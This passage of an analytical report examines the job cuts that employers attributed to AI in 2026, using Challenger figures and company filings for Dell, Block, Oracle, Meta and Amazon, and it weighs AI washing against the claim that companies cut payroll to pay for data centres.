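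If Challenger did count Dell's 11,000 job cuts under AI, they made AI the top reason for cuts in March. Without them, AI would have ranked fifth, behind closings, restructuring, market and economic conditions, and cost-cutting. They would also make up 40% of the 27,645 cuts attributed to AI in the first quarter. Even without Dell, AI would have topped the table in April, when employers attributed 21,490 cuts to it, by far the largest category that month according to CME Group.

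Challenger relies on the reason an employer gives, so counting Dell's cuts under AI would be hard to justify. The workforce section of Dell's filing refers to "disciplined cost management" alongside "business modernization initiatives" and does not mention AI as a cause. In describing its strategy, Dell calls AI the next wave of innovation and then says it wants to cut costs by using new technology to improve its business processes. Dell doesn't connect these passages when it explains the decline in its workforce, though a reader could infer from them that AI helped it operate with fewer people.

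Such indirect wording might have fit better in Challenger's category for technological updates, but that category had no cuts in March. The firm may have relied on press coverage as well as the filing. Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year* (2026), for instance, discussed Dell's decline alongside worries about AI-driven layoffs and cited Reuters in linking shrinking workforces to the cost of competing in AI infrastructure. Andy Challenger also takes a broad view of the subject, arguing in Blumenfeld's account of April that the money for the jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the work.

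### AI in Dell's business

Dell sells servers that other companies use to train and run AI models. Its revenue from them rose from $9.3 billion to $24.7 billion in the year it lost 11,000 employees. That increase made up 86% of Dell's total revenue growth. Its own capital expenditure, including software development, was almost flat at $2.6 billion.

Dell Technologies (2026) reported record revenue of $113.5 billion and record cash flow from operations of $11.2 billion, and announced a 20% dividend increase and authorization to buy back another $10 billion of its shares. Dell could have afforded to keep more of its staff, so the claim that companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI fits it poorly, at least if that means cutting payroll to fund data centers.

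AI may also have contributed to the cuts indirectly, by changing what Dell sells, even if it did none of the departed employees' work. AI servers are less profitable per dollar of sales than much of what Dell sells, and as their share of the business grew, the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of products and services) fell from 22.2% to 20.0%. Dell still increased its operating income by 31%, partly because operating expenses fell from 15.7% of revenue to 12.8%. Most of that drop came from higher sales, but the expenses themselves also fell by $455 million, equal to about a quarter of the $1.9 billion increase in operating income. A company moving into a low-margin business has a good reason to keep its sales and administrative staff small.

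There is little evidence of direct replacement. Andy Challenger's example in the March release was coding, but Dell's savings came from selling, general and administrative expenses, which fell by 4%. Dell attributes that drop mainly to lower headcount. Research and development expenses rose by 3%, and because they consist mostly of personnel costs, there is little sign that the engineering payroll shrank. Severance costs were also mainly in selling, general and administrative departments, according to Fox Business.

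Sales is a more plausible place to look for automation. From August 2025 to January 2026, a Dell executive was in charge of modernizing the company's global sales, which included automating parts of the sales process. The filing's short biography of him does not mention AI or job cuts. Bob Venero, whose company Future Tech Enterprise sells Dell products, told CRN that Dell's investment in AI was making it more efficient and accurate. He also attributed the smaller workforce to market conditions and older corporate deals. Venero is not a Dell insider, he has a commercial interest in the company, and he gave no examples of jobs that AI had taken over.

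Dell's cuts are thus weak evidence for either of Andy Challenger's explanations, though they probably made up most of the total that ranked AI first among reasons for layoffs in March. Ordinary cost control explains more of the record, including the headcount declines that began before Dell's AI server business began growing quickly.

In its March filing, Dell planned further reorganizations and limits on outside hiring for the financial year ending on 29 January 2027, and expected sales of AI servers to grow. If Dell's workforce shrinks again and Challenger repeats its method, the jobs lost during 2026 will count as technology cuts in the first quarter of 2027.

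## Block's 4,000 job cuts and the companies that blamed AI

Block told its investors directly that AI was behind its job cuts, whereas Dell had not said how much AI contributed to its shrinking workforce. On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, announced that the company would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, saying that AI tools allowed it to operate with a much smaller staff. Block, based in Oakland, California, owns the payment app Cash App and Square, which handles card payments for shops.

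In a letter to shareholders quoted by the payments news site Payments Dive, Dorsey wrote, "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company." He argued that a much smaller team using the tools Block was building could do more and do it better, and that the tools were improving faster every week. The cuts would leave Block with just over 6,000 people.

Dorsey wrote on X that the new way of working came from AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams", as quoted in Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026). Amazon had also wanted flatter teams when it cut 16,000 jobs a month earlier, but it denied that AI was the main reason. This difference in how the companies explained similar changes is enough for Challenger's AI count to include Block's layoff but not Amazon's, which was four times as large.

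Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios described the reaction as a standing ovation that gave other chief executives permission, or even an incentive, to consider similar cuts. Block had announced the layoffs alongside fourth-quarter results that beat its guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M*. Some of the rise may have been a response to those results. Investors would also have welcomed the savings if Block had employed too many people, so the rise is poor evidence that AI could do the work.

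### Where Block appears in the Challenger figures

Challenger almost certainly counted Block's 4,000 cuts under Technology, which had 11,039 cuts in February, even though Block is a financial technology company and Challenger has a separate FinTech category. The *Challenger Report August 2026* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) lists 7,347 FinTech cuts from January to August. Of those, 5,731 came in May and 225 in August, which leaves 1,391 for the other six months, too few to include Block's.

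Without Block's cuts, the sector's first-quarter total would fall from 52,050 to 48,050, still 13% above the first quarter of 2024. The claim that the quarter was the highest since 2023 therefore depends less on Block than on Amazon or Dell.

Employers attributed 4,680 job cuts to AI in February, according to Blumenfeld. Challenger did not name Block in that month's release, but Block is one of the clearest cases of an employer citing AI. If Challenger counted all 4,000 of Block's cuts under AI that month, Block made up 85% of the total, and all other US employers accounted for about 680. If Challenger also counted Dell's 11,000 cuts under AI, the two companies made up 54% of the 27,645 cuts attributed to AI in the first quarter.

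### Was AI the reason at Block?

Critics attributed the cuts to over-hiring during the pandemic instead. Dorsey told online commenters that he had over-hired but that Block had dealt with the problem two years earlier, Fortune (2026) reported in March. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), which reported that Block had been restructuring its business and staffing since 2024 while its stock lagged, and had already eliminated jobs in a rolling series of cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Block had invested heavily in AI tools and built one of its own, called Goose. The 4,000 job cuts could have come from either the staffing correction or the adoption of AI.

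Dorsey's target doesn't settle the question. He wanted Block to earn at least $2 million in gross profit per person, compared with $500,000 from 2019 to 2024. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells. Block's gross profit was $2.87 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, PYMNTS reported, or about $11.5 billion a year at that pace. That is $1.15 million for each of 10,000 employees, and $1.9 million for each of 6,000. The layoffs alone would bring Block close to the target even if the remaining employees became no more productive, as long as gross profit held up after the cuts.

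By the same arithmetic, gross profit per person had more than doubled from Dorsey's baseline before the layoffs began. AI may have helped, but ordinary growth and two years of smaller staff cuts would have helped too.

Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, offered more direct evidence, saying that developer velocity, roughly the pace at which engineers complete work, had risen more than 40% since September as teams adopted AI tools. A 40% gain would let Block maintain its previous output with about 29% fewer engineers. A 40% cut would require a 67% productivity gain to keep output the same.

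A 40% gain in five months is impressive if velocity measures useful work and not just the amount of code. But the figure covers only engineers, and Block cut about 40% of the whole company. Block cut further than its published productivity figure would support, unless Ahuja's "more than 40%" was well below the actual gain or the other departments had gained even more.

Dorsey's view of how to carry out layoffs may explain the gap. He argued that repeated rounds of cuts are destructive and one large cut is better, according to Fortune. A chief executive who believes this, and who expects AI tools to keep improving every week, has a reason to cut now all the jobs he expects not to need later. The size of the layoff would then partly reflect a forecast. Stephen Miles, a leadership expert who told Fortune that the move was "exceptionally executed", praised Dorsey's self-belief that the company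 could be even better with fewer people. The need for self-belief suggests that the tools had not already taken over the work.

Block's early results after the layoffs are of little use for testing that forecast. The *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published on 7 May, covers a quarter that ended less than five weeks after the announcement. Profit is also a poor measure, because Block has counted share-based pay as an expense in its adjusted earnings per share since 2025, so a smaller staff should improve that figure even if the company gets less done. Good evidence would be a year or more of steady product releases and customer service without much rehiring, and it is too early for that.

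AI probably allowed Block to operate with fewer engineers, but it is much less clear that AI accounts for all 4,000 job cuts. Even so, Block was using AI tools and had at least one figure for their effect, which makes its explanation more credible than most.

### Two ways to lose a job to AI

In April, Andy Challenger discussed the March figures in *AI*, an article in the trade publication IT Brew. He said that more and more technology companies "directly attribute their job cut announcements to artificial intelligence", which could mean either of two things. Some companies were directly replacing jobs with AI, he said, while others were cutting staff in parts of the business that they had made a lower priority as they moved toward AI.

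When AI replaces a worker, the company still wants the work done and uses software to do it. Dorsey's claim that a smaller team could do more roughly fits this description, although in his account the remaining employees do the work with the help of AI. When a company moves resources toward AI, it may no longer want the old work done. In the March release, Blumenfeld described layoffs at Meta's Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets, as part of a pivot to AI. A headset designer laid off in such a pivot has lost the job because of AI in some sense, even if no AI system can design a headset.

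If AI tools can replace a company's programmers, any other company can buy similar tools, and the layoffs could spread to banks and hospitals. Layoffs caused by a change of priorities, however, should mostly affect companies investing heavily in AI, and could stop if those companies run short of money or lose interest.

In principle, one can tell the two apart by looking at the work the laid-off employees did. Replacement is plausible if a support team loses half its staff and still serves as many customers equally well, but not if the company closes the product the team supported. Employers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to check, and Challenger's "Artificial Intelligence" category doesn't distinguish between the two. Andy Challenger also combined them when he told IT Brew that all of these reasons together had kept technology at the top of the firm's list of industries.

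### AI-attributed cuts from January to November

In December 2025 employers attributed only 142 job cuts to AI. The table below shows the number attributed to AI in each month of 2026, alongside technology cuts for any reason. The AI figures for May come from CME Group, and those for October and November come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). September's AI count, October's technology count and some of the running totals come from subtraction.

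| Month of 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all cuts | Technology cuts, any reason | AI-attributed cuts since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 7% | 22,291 | 79,449 |
| February | 4,680 | 10% | 11,039 | 84,129 |
| March | 15,341 | 25% | 18,720 | 99,470 |
| April | 21,490 | 26% | 33,361 | 120,960 |
| May | 38,579 | 40% | 38,242 | 159,539 |
| June | 14,029 | 31% | 15,503 | 173,568 |
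| July | 10,970 | 33% | 9,867 | 184,538 |
| August | 3,462 | 7% | 6,103 | 188,000 |
| September | 3,961 | 9% | 10,799 | 191,961 |
| October | 1,265 | 3% | 5,576 | 193,226 |
| November | 20,992 | 28% | 6,949 | 214,218 |

AI was the most common reason for job cuts in each of the five months from March to July, which together account for 71% of the year's AI-attributed cuts. The rise from February to May looks like rapid acceleration. It began just after Axios suggested that other chief executives might follow Block, and some may have done so. Snapchat's owner, Snap, and the workplace software maker Atlassian were among the technology companies that cited AI for large layoffs in 2026, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

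The timing is weak evidence of imitation, though. Most of March's increase probably came from Dell, whose workforce had been shrinking for three years. Large layoffs also take time to plan, so some companies that announced cuts in the spring had probably decided on them before Block's shares rose. They could still have copied Dorsey's explanation when they announced the cuts.

In May, employers attributed 337 more cuts to AI than the technology sector announced for all reasons, so at least that many of the AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. The true number was probably higher. But AI still played little part in layoffs across most of the economy. According to Blumenfeld, when the July figures came out, Challenger's records contained only one health care layoff attributed to AI, which affected 39 people at a California telehealth provider in October 2025.

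AI-attributed cuts then fell 97% between May and October, to 1,265, while cuts for all reasons fell by only 55%. AI systems did not become less capable over those months, so the count must reflect more than what the technology can do.

Fewer technology layoffs explain only part of the fall in cuts attributed to AI. The sector announced 10,799 cuts in September, according to 李 (2026), in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*. That was more than in July, yet the number of cuts that employers in all industries attributed to AI fell from 10,970 in July to 3,961 in September. The comparison isn't exact, because some of July's AI-attributed cuts came from outside the sector, including Visa's. Still, it suggests that technology companies had begun to cite AI less often for their layoffs, or that different companies were making cuts in September, for different reasons.

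In August Andy Challenger predicted that companies would word their announcements more carefully as regulations took shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. Three quiet months fit his prediction but don't confirm it, because a single large employer can change the count so much.

That is probably what happened in November, when AI-attributed cuts rose from 1,265 to 20,992. Technology companies cut 6,949 jobs that month, so at least 14,043 of the AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds, came from other industries. Andy Challenger was therefore right that consumer product makers and insurers were now citing AI too. The trade publication Human Resources Director cites the insurer Allstate and Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons for the product-supply cuts it plans by 2030.

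Procter & Gamble may account for most of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI in November. Employers in Ohio, where the company is based, announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld. The consumer products industry announced 16,807. Technology and insurance together announced only 12,660, so some of the AI cuts must have come from other industries. Consumer products is the most likely source of much of the remainder.

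If so, the rebound depends heavily on a Procter & Gamble plan that runs until 2030 and that the company attributed only partly to AI. Challenger lists each cut under a single reason, so all of an employer's cuts can count toward the AI total even if it gave several reasons. Block's explanation was about tools its staff already used. Procter & Gamble's plan depends more on what automation can do over the next four years, and the company could still change it in that time.

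### The two cumulative totals for March

Challenger's March PDF gives a total of 107,094 instead of the correct 99,470 because the firm counted January's cuts twice in its February release. That release gave a cumulative total of 91,753, which was 7,624 too high. The correct total at the end of January was 79,449, and adding February's 4,680 cuts gives 84,129. Someone probably added the year-to-date figure of 12,304 instead, which includes January and gives exactly 91,753. The firm then added March's 15,341 cuts to the inflated total for the PDF and to the correct one for the web page.

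The March web page also gives two conflicting year-to-date figures for AI-attributed cuts in 2026. The correct figure is 27,645, but a few lines below it Challenger left in a sentence from February giving 12,304. The later cumulative totals, including the 214,218 for November, are consistent with the monthly counts.

The error inflated the March total by about 8%, but this matters less than the uncertainty about what the figures mean. If Challenger misclassified Dell's cuts, the same total could change by 11,000.

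### AI washing

AI washing, in layoffs, means attributing cuts to AI when a company is making them mainly for other reasons. In January 2026, before Block's announcement, the research firm Forrester argued that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature AI applications ready to take over the work, and that they were using future AI to explain cuts made for financial reasons. Molly Kinder, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, said companies have a motive to do this because investors would rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that its business is in trouble.

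Block's business was doing well by its own measures, so Dorsey had no obvious failure to hide, although a lagging share price gave him some reason to want a better story. Block also had working AI tools, unlike the companies Forrester described. Dorsey may still have engaged in a narrower kind of AI-washing by using AI to explain a cut larger than the tools could yet support, and some of the extra jobs cut may have been left over from earlier hiring.

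Forrester's argument probably also applies to other companies with less evidence to cite. Docebo, which sells an AI-based training platform, found that 91% of organizations had not used AI to fundamentally change their workforce, one of its executives told IT Brew. Docebo profits when employers think they need help with AI, so the figure deserves some suspicion. It also doesn't contradict the Challenger count, because a few large employers can announce most of the cuts. But it suggests that reorganizing work around AI tools takes much more than buying them.

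In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Andy Challenger gives a modest example of a successful use of AI. One large company built a system to answer employees' questions about its handbook and benefits, which gave human resources staff more time to talk with employees about their careers. The system took over some of the staff's tasks, but he did not suggest that it had eliminated their jobs. The article offers a rule of thumb that an AI plan looks much like ordinary cost-cutting if it doesn't specify the work it redesigns. In the same article, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, dismisses the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse. Whether it is doing so has to be judged from employment data rather than announcements.

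A good reply to the AI-washing argument is that companies used to avoid mentioning AI. If so, the counts from earlier years were misleadingly low, and the high counts of 2026 partly reflect employers becoming more honest. Challenger's "Technological Update (possibly AI)" category supports this. It held 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only 12, all at Montefiore, from January to August 2026. It seems more likely that employers began naming AI explicitly than that vague technology-related layoffs really vanished in the year that explicit AI layoffs multiplied.

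Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, 160% more than the 54,836 in all of 2025. If the 2025 total also includes the 20,219 cuts that Challenger filed as "possibly AI", it rises to 75,055 and the increase falls to 90%. However, some of those additional cuts may have had nothing to do with AI.

AI washing and earlier silence both make the growth look faster than it was, although people often present them as opposing explanations. If companies hid AI's role in 2025 and exaggerated it in 2026, the count was too low in the first year and too high in the second, so the number of jobs that AI actually eliminated grew by less than the published figures suggest.

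That conclusion would be wrong if employers were still greatly understating AI's role in 2026. Some had good reason to, because blaming AI can drive away current and prospective employees, as Andy Challenger pointed out. The Challenger report would also omit any jobs that AI takes over gradually as vacancies go unfilled, even if employers were candid about AI.

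## Oracle, Meta and the cost of AI

Oracle and Meta were both laying off staff when Challenger published its March report, which gives no number for either company. In *Why Seattle tech companies are still laying off workers*, an April article in the Seattle Times, Halverson reported that the first-quarter technology total of 52,050 left out both. That is clearly true of Oracle, a database and cloud computing company, because Challenger noted that Oracle had not released a total. It is less certain for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, because Blumenfeld mentions its layoffs in Reality Labs without saying whether the total includes them.

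Quinn reports that Meta cut 700 jobs in March, all in Reality Labs, while a headline in FOX 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push* gives roughly 700 across several teams. Adding 700 cuts would raise the quarter's technology total by little more than 1%, whereas Oracle's layoffs would have raised it by about a fifth even at the lowest figure in the press.

### How many people Oracle laid off

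At about 6 a.m. local time on 31 March, Oracle employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received emails telling them it was their last working day, according to The Next Web (2026). Oracle immediately cut off their access to its systems. The emails gave the reason as "a broader organizational change", FOX 35 Orlando reported. An Oracle spokesperson declined to comment, according to The Washington Times (2026).

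The figure of up to 30,000 comes from the investment bank TD Cowen, which estimated the cuts at 20,000 to 30,000. On 5 March, a social media account quoted in IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoffs 2026* (2026) gave the same range as the number of jobs Oracle might cut. The range was therefore a forecast, made weeks before the emails went out. By late April, the top of the range was being reported as fact. eWeek's *Tech Sector Cuts 45,800 Jobs in March* (2026), which draws on Layoffs.fyi, reported that Oracle had cut approximately 30,000 jobs, about 12,000 of them in India. That entry made up two-thirds of Layoffs.fyi's March total and a third of its first-quarter total.

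Oracle reported in its annual filing in June that it had about 141,000 employees on 31 May 2026, down from 162,000 a year earlier, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026). As with Dell, the 21,000 drop is a net change in headcount, although Engadget's headline calls it layoffs. It includes an earlier round of layoffs in the summer of 2025 and is reduced by any hiring during the year. Some employees abroad who received notice in March may also still have been on the payroll at the end of May.

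Oracle's workforce fell by a confirmed 21,000 over the year, and the company has not confirmed a figure for the March layoffs alone. A layoff of 30,000 is possible, but Oracle would have had to hire at least 9,000 people in the same year or still have thousands of laid-off staff on its payroll.

Many of those who left Oracle were laid off. The company spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs in the year to May 2026, nearly five times the $374 million it spent the year before, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI driven transition* (2026). That is about $88,000 for each of the 21,000 jobs cut.

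Oracle's filing listed AI among several reasons for the job cuts, along with changes in management, products and strategy, performance issues, and acquisitions, according to RTTNews' *Oracle cuts about 21000 jobs in FY26 amid increasing AI adoption*. Oracle also warned that its use of AI could lead to further reductions. Such a long list reads like standard legal language, and it does little to show whether Oracle cut jobs because AI replaced workers or to offset the cost of AI.

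More layoffs followed in September. In *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, Millward (2026) compiled a list of the affected departments from dozens of LinkedIn posts by self-described former employees. The departments included Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, which is building the company's AI data centers.

### Meta's cut of about 8,000

Meta's layoffs are much better documented. On 23 April its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff in a memo that the company would lay off 10% of its workforce, or about 8,000 people, on 20 May and would not fill 6,000 jobs it had planned to hire for. Bloomberg published the memo, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed to NPR that the report was accurate, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

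The Next Web (2026) added the two numbers and called the result an effective reduction of 14,000 positions. That is a fair measure of how much smaller Meta would be than it had planned, but nobody was working in the 6,000 open roles. The article also reported that Meta was planning further cuts for the second half of the year but had not decided their size or timing.

Two days before the layoffs, Gale told staff that Meta was moving 7,000 other employees into new groups working on AI agents, apps and related products. She described the new structure as "flatter", with "smaller teams", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Nearly as many people moved into AI work as lost their jobs, so Meta was changing its priorities as well as cutting staff.

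Meta's headcount fell from 77,986 at the end of March, according to its first-quarter results (Meta, 2026), to 75,472 at the end of June. That drop of about 2,500 understates the May cut because the June figure still included approximately 8,000 people affected by it, according to the second-quarter results (Meta, 2026). Without them, Meta had about 67,500 employees. The company recorded $1.18 billion in severance expenses, or roughly $147,000 per affected employee.

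### When Challenger counted the cuts

Challenger records job cuts when an employer announces a number, so it almost certainly counted Meta's 8,000 in April, although the layoffs took place in May. They would make up about a quarter of April's 33,361 technology cuts.

Blumenfeld names neither Meta nor Oracle in the April report, so readers can only guess which reason Challenger recorded for Meta. Artificial Intelligence, with 21,490 cuts that month, and Cost-Cutting, with 12,912, were both large enough to include Meta's 8,000, and both fit Gale's memo. Andy Challenger said in the release that technology companies were "often citing AI spend and innovation". If spending on AI is enough for the AI category, a company can add thousands of cuts to the AI total by saying it needs the money for data centers, even if it doesn't use AI for any of the work.

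Oracle's cuts are harder to find in Challenger's monthly totals. Challenger had taken Dell's number from an annual filing, and doing the same for Oracle would have added 21,000 cuts in June. But the whole technology sector had only 15,503 cuts in June and 9,867 in July, so Challenger cannot have counted all of Oracle's in either month.

April is also unlikely. Only the AI category was large enough to include 20,000 cuts that month, and including them would have left fewer than 1,500 for Snap and every other employer that cited AI. May's total of 38,242 technology cuts could more easily have included them. Challenger may also have counted Oracle's cuts in stages, as notices and press reports came in, or never counted all of them.

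The omission of Oracle from the first quarter partly offsets the doubtful inclusion of Dell. Without Dell's 11,000 jobs, the quarter's technology total would be 41,050, just below the first quarter of 2024. Engadget gives 10,000 as the low end of press estimates for Oracle's March layoffs, and adding those would bring the total to 51,050, comfortably the highest since 2023. Some of Oracle's cuts were abroad, but so were some of Amazon's and probably many of Dell's. Challenger's ranking is therefore probably right, even if Dell should not have been counted.

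### The claim that companies cut payroll to pay for AI

Meta was unusually direct about why it was cutting jobs. Gale wrote that the cuts would help Meta run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making". Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors on 29 April that a leaner company could move faster and would help offset its "substantial investments", according to HR Dive (2026). Neither said in these remarks that AI could do the departing employees' work.

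Caroline Walsh, a managing vice president in the research firm Gartner's human resources practice, thought this was the more common reason for layoffs. She told Halverson that the layoffs "may be more related to AI costs", and that companies betting on AI were looking for "transfusions of cash" to keep up with the bills. "We're not seeing large companies lay off people just because of productivity gains," she said. That doesn't rule out productivity gains as a partial cause, as they may have been at Block.

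Andy Challenger made a similar argument in March, when he said budgets were moving to AI. His April version, that AI was replacing "the money for those roles" even where it was not replacing the roles, is hard to test because it fits any company that spends less on staff and more on AI, even one that would have made the same layoffs without spending on AI.

The cost explanation depends on a stronger claim, that the company would have kept more employees if it had spent less on AI. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the savings from layoffs are similar in size to the AI spending, whether the company was short of cash, and whether layoffs rose as AI spending did.

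Some survey evidence is consistent with Walsh's view. HR Dive cites a March survey by ResumeBuilder.com, a career website, which suggested that by the end of the year 26% of companies would have laid off workers to fund AI and 54% would have cut pay or benefits. These figures are partly forecasts, and respondents may prefer to give AI investment as the reason rather than weak sales.

Another possible explanation for Oracle's layoffs is that it had more staff than it needed, regardless of what it spent on chips. It earns much less revenue per employee than competitors such as Microsoft, according to S&P Global data cited by eWeek.

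### What the four companies spend

Capital expenditure at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle goes mostly to data centers and the chips inside them. Free cash flow, in the table below, is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. A negative figure means the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference.

The figures for Meta and most of those for Amazon come from the companies' results, including the 2025 results of Amazon (2026) and Meta (2026). *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) gives Amazon's latest spending plan, and *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives Meta's. Halverson reports Microsoft's spending. Oracle's spending and cash flow figures come from *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs, Posts Negative $23.7B Free Cash Flow*, a summary of its results, and the information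 on its financing comes from Canadian HR Reporter's *Oracle cuts up to 30,000 jobs worldwide*. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May.

| Company | Capital expenditure, 2025 | Capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow | Debt and new financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | about $220 billion (plan) | $11.2 billion in 2025; −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026 | $15.7 billion of new long-term debt in 2025 |
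| Microsoft | over $88 billion | $72.4 billion in the first half | — | — |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion (plan) | $43.6 billion in 2025; about $11 billion from January to September 2026 | long-term debt of $58.7 billion in December 2025 and $83.7 billion in June 2026 |
| Oracle | about $21 billion | $55.7 billion | −$23.7 billion in the year to May 2026 | $45–50 billion in debt and equity in 2026 |

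The companies define capital expenditure slightly differently. Meta includes some lease payments, while Amazon subtracts property sales and incentives from its $131.8 billion in purchases to reach $128 billion. These differences are very small compared with the growth in spending. Amazon's planned spending is up by 72%, and Meta's is up by 94% at the middle of its range. Oracle's spending rose by 162%. Microsoft spent more than four-fifths as much in half a financial year as it did in the whole of the previous one.

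The plans also kept growing during the year. In January Meta expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, and by October it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion. Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July. Oracle's next plan was for $70 billion, according to the headline of Telecomlive's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs as AI push reshapes company* (2026).

### How much the layoffs could pay for

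If each job costs the employer $250,000 a year in salary, shares, benefits and overheads, Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January would save $4 billion a year. That is 1.8% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026, or less than seven days of that spending. The assumed cost per job is plausible for corporate staff in the United States but too high for many of those abroad.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other cuts. It uses the middle of Meta's range and Oracle's spending in the year to May 2026. The last column compares the saving with the increase in capital expenditure from the previous year. This is a fairer test because the companies were already spending the earlier amount before these layoffs.

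| Cut | Jobs | Yearly saving | Share of capital expenditure | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, January 2026 | 16,000 | $4.0 billion | 1.8% | 4% |
| Amazon, October 2025 and January 2026 | 30,000 | $7.5 billion | 3.4% | 8% |
| Meta, May 2026 | 8,000 | $2.0 billion | 1.4% | 3% |
| Oracle, year to May 2026 | 21,000 | $5.3 billion | 9.4% | 15% |

Amazon and Meta could not have paid for their data centers by cutting jobs. Even if each job cost $500,000 a year, double the assumed figure, Amazon's January cuts would save the equivalent of only 3.6% of its capital expenditure. Amazon added $20 billion to its spending plan in July, five times what those cuts would save in a year at the original $250,000 per job. Meta raised the midpoint of its planned spending range by $15 billion between January and October, more than seven times what its May layoffs would save in a year.

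The cost explanation is more plausible for Oracle, whose saving equals about a fifth of its $23.7 billion free cash flow shortfall. But $250,000 per job is probably too high for Oracle, because 92,000 of its remaining 141,000 employees work outside the United States. At an average of $100,000 per job, the saving would be $2.1 billion, or just under 4% of capital expenditure. The social media post that IBTimes UK quotes put the cash freed by cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs at $8 billion to $10 billion, or roughly $330,000 to $400,000 per job. That is hard to believe if thousands of those jobs were in India.

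Oracle raised $45 billion to $50 billion in 2026 through borrowing and share sales, about nine times the larger estimate of what its job cuts would save. TD Cowen estimated that Oracle's plans would require $156 billion in total capital spending, according to Canadian HR Reporter.

Severance also reduces the first year's saving. Meta's severance expenses equal 59% of the $2 billion, and Oracle's exit costs equal 35% of the $5.3 billion. A company that urgently needed cash this quarter would get little from a layoff.

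### Why a small saving can still matter

Payroll savings don't have to cover the full cost of AI to matter to investors, who judge a company by its profit margins and cash flow. Saving a few billion dollars can improve both.

Accounting rules strengthen this argument. A company deducts wages from its profit in the year it pays them, but it spreads the cost of a data center over the years it expects to use it, as a yearly charge called depreciation. The effect on profit therefore depends on how the saving from layoffs compares with the rise in depreciation, which is much smaller than the rise in capital expenditure.

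Meta's depreciation and amortization (the same kind of charge for intangible assets) rose by $4.1 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. At $250,000 per job, 8,000 fewer employees would save $1 billion in six months, about a quarter of the increase. Amazon's equivalent charges, which also include video content and leases, rose by $13 billion in 2025. The January cuts would cover 31% of that increase, and both rounds together would cover 58%. The layoffs pay for very little of the construction, but they can offset a good part of its early effect on profits. This offset will not last if spending keeps rising, because each year's new data centers add to depreciation while the saving from a layoff stays the same.

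Savings mattered particularly to Meta because it had told investors in January that its operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025 despite the extra spending on infrastructure, and it repeated this in July. Its free cash flow for the second quarter was only $784 million. A saving of $500 million per quarter is large compared with that, though tiny next to the quarter's $31.1 billion of capital expenditure.

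Meta bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. It also raised $24.9 billion in long-term debt in the second quarter. Each of these provided more than ten times the yearly saving from the May layoffs.

It is also unclear whether Meta was cutting its total pay. In January it expected employee compensation to be the second-largest source of growth in its 2026 expenses, because it was hiring technical staff, particularly for AI. Share-based pay alone rose by $4.7 billion in the first half of the year, more than double what cutting 8,000 jobs would save in twelve months. At least part of the money seems to have moved from some employees to others, which is still a shift of budgets toward AI, as Andy Challenger described it.

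Amazon has the weakest case for needing the money. Jassy denied that finances had driven the October cuts, and the company's operations generated $139.5 billion in cash in 2025. But its free cash flow that year was only $11.2 billion, so $4 billion was still a significant amount.

### Whether the savings last

Walsh thought companies were using layoffs to fund AI, but she was skeptical of the approach. She told Halverson that some laid-off workers return as contractors "because the work still needs to be done". Those contractors also cost money, but they aren't included in headcount.

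Gartner reported in October 2025 that 65% of organizations had gone through several rounds of cost cutting in recent years, but only 11% had sustained their savings into a third year. Companies rehired or retrained staff, who then asked for higher salaries. The finding covers cost cutting in general, not layoffs at companies that build data centers, and Gartner sells advice to managers who want to do better. Even so, the finding is a poor sign for a plan to fund years of construction with a smaller payroll. If Amazon's January saving lasted two years, it would come to $8 billion, while Amazon expects its spending to rise markedly again in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

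AI could make this round of cuts last longer than earlier ones. If the tools keep improving, a company that cut jobs to save money may never need to refill them, so both cost and AI would explain the loss of those jobs.

### Investors' doubts from April to October

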